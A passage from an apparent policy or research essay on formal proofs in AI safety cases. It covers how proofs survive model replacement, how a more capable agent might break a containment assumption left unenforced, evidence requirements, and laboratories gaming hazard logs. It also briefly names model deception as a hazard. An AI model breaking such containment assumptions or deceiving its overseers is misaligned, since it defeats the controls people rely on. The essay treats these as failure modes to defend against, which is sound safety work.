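Proofs about the surrounding software generally remain valid when the laboratory replaces the model. The theorem about the unpacker, for example, still holds because the model isn't part of it. A new compiler version or library can break a proof because it changes the compiled program. A computer can then recheck the proof and show which steps no longer work, and AI agents could do much of the repair.

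A hash check can miss an important change in the agent's abilities. Suppose the engineers left an assumption unenforced because the current agent couldn't work out how to break it. A more capable agent might break it, even though the unpacker and its hash are the same. Zhao's system would catch this only if the record listed the model as a dependency of the assumption. The ninth objective should therefore require the record to list the model as a dependency of every assumption about what an agent cannot do.

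Automatic restoration should likewise use only versions whose proofs are valid for the current model and hardware. Otherwise, an alarm could make the system go back to last month's version even if that version contains an unpacker with a known flaw.

As Lee and colleagues describe, a supplier may also change its model without notifying the companies that use it. Such a company can still rely on a proof about its own gateway, but any evidence that depends on the model's behaviour should expire unless the supplier guarantees a fixed version.

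### Little service history

The FAA expects applicants who want to reuse approved flight software to first examine how it performed in earlier installations and fix any safety problems. Aviation's objectives also have a track record from decades of flights, while the ten objectives above have none. Nobody knows whether a proof that met those ten would prevent the failures it was meant to prevent.

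Laboratories could start building a record by continuing to run the dropped tests for a trial period without relying on them. If a test found a memory error in a program that had a valid proof, assessors would learn that one of the objectives was too weak. But the evidence would accumulate slowly. After 20 proofs without such a contradiction, assessors could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was no higher than 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such proofs.

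AI can produce proofs quickly enough to reach such numbers. Anthropic's no-crash proofs alone cover 239 fuzz-test entry points. But these proofs share a proof checker and a formal model of Linux. A mistake in either could affect all of them, so they should not count as 239 separate trials.

There is no good way to learn from a record of failures when the failures are catastrophes. Aviation learned partly from accidents that were terrible but limited. An AI laboratory can't wait for catastrophes to happen, and a long period without one may only mean that the models were not yet capable of causing one.

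### The incentive to prove what is easy

A laboratory under pressure to show progress will naturally prove what its tools prove well, such as freedom from memory errors. Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely confirms what the company has already decided, and Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could inadvertently become this. An automatic gate could make the problem worse by showing hundreds of passed checks for minor properties.

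Rules could require a laboratory to write a dated hazard log before it starts work on proofs, so that it can't choose its hazards to match its theorems. The laboratory would also have to disclose the properties it tried and failed to prove. An assessor who saw twelve proofs about file handling and three abandoned attempts on the network gateway would know to examine the gateway more closely.

A laboratory could still manipulate the log. In the unpacker case, it might list eight kinds of memory error as separate hazards. The proof would then cover eight hazards out of thirteen instead of one out of six, even though the system hadn't changed. Assessors should decide how to group the hazards, probably by how they lead to harm.

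Lowering the thresholds gave GPT-2 and BERT better certificates but made both nearly useless as filters. This suggests that a laboratory that reports a certificate should also report what it gave up to get it, such as the share of harmless requests that the classifier now blocks.

These measures can stop a laboratory from getting credit for an easy proof, but they can't make it possible to prove something harder. A regulator could go further and refuse to consider any proof until the laboratory had submitted evidence on the largest hazard in its log. If that hazard were deception by the model, the evidence would have to come from testing the model's behaviour and studying its internal workings.
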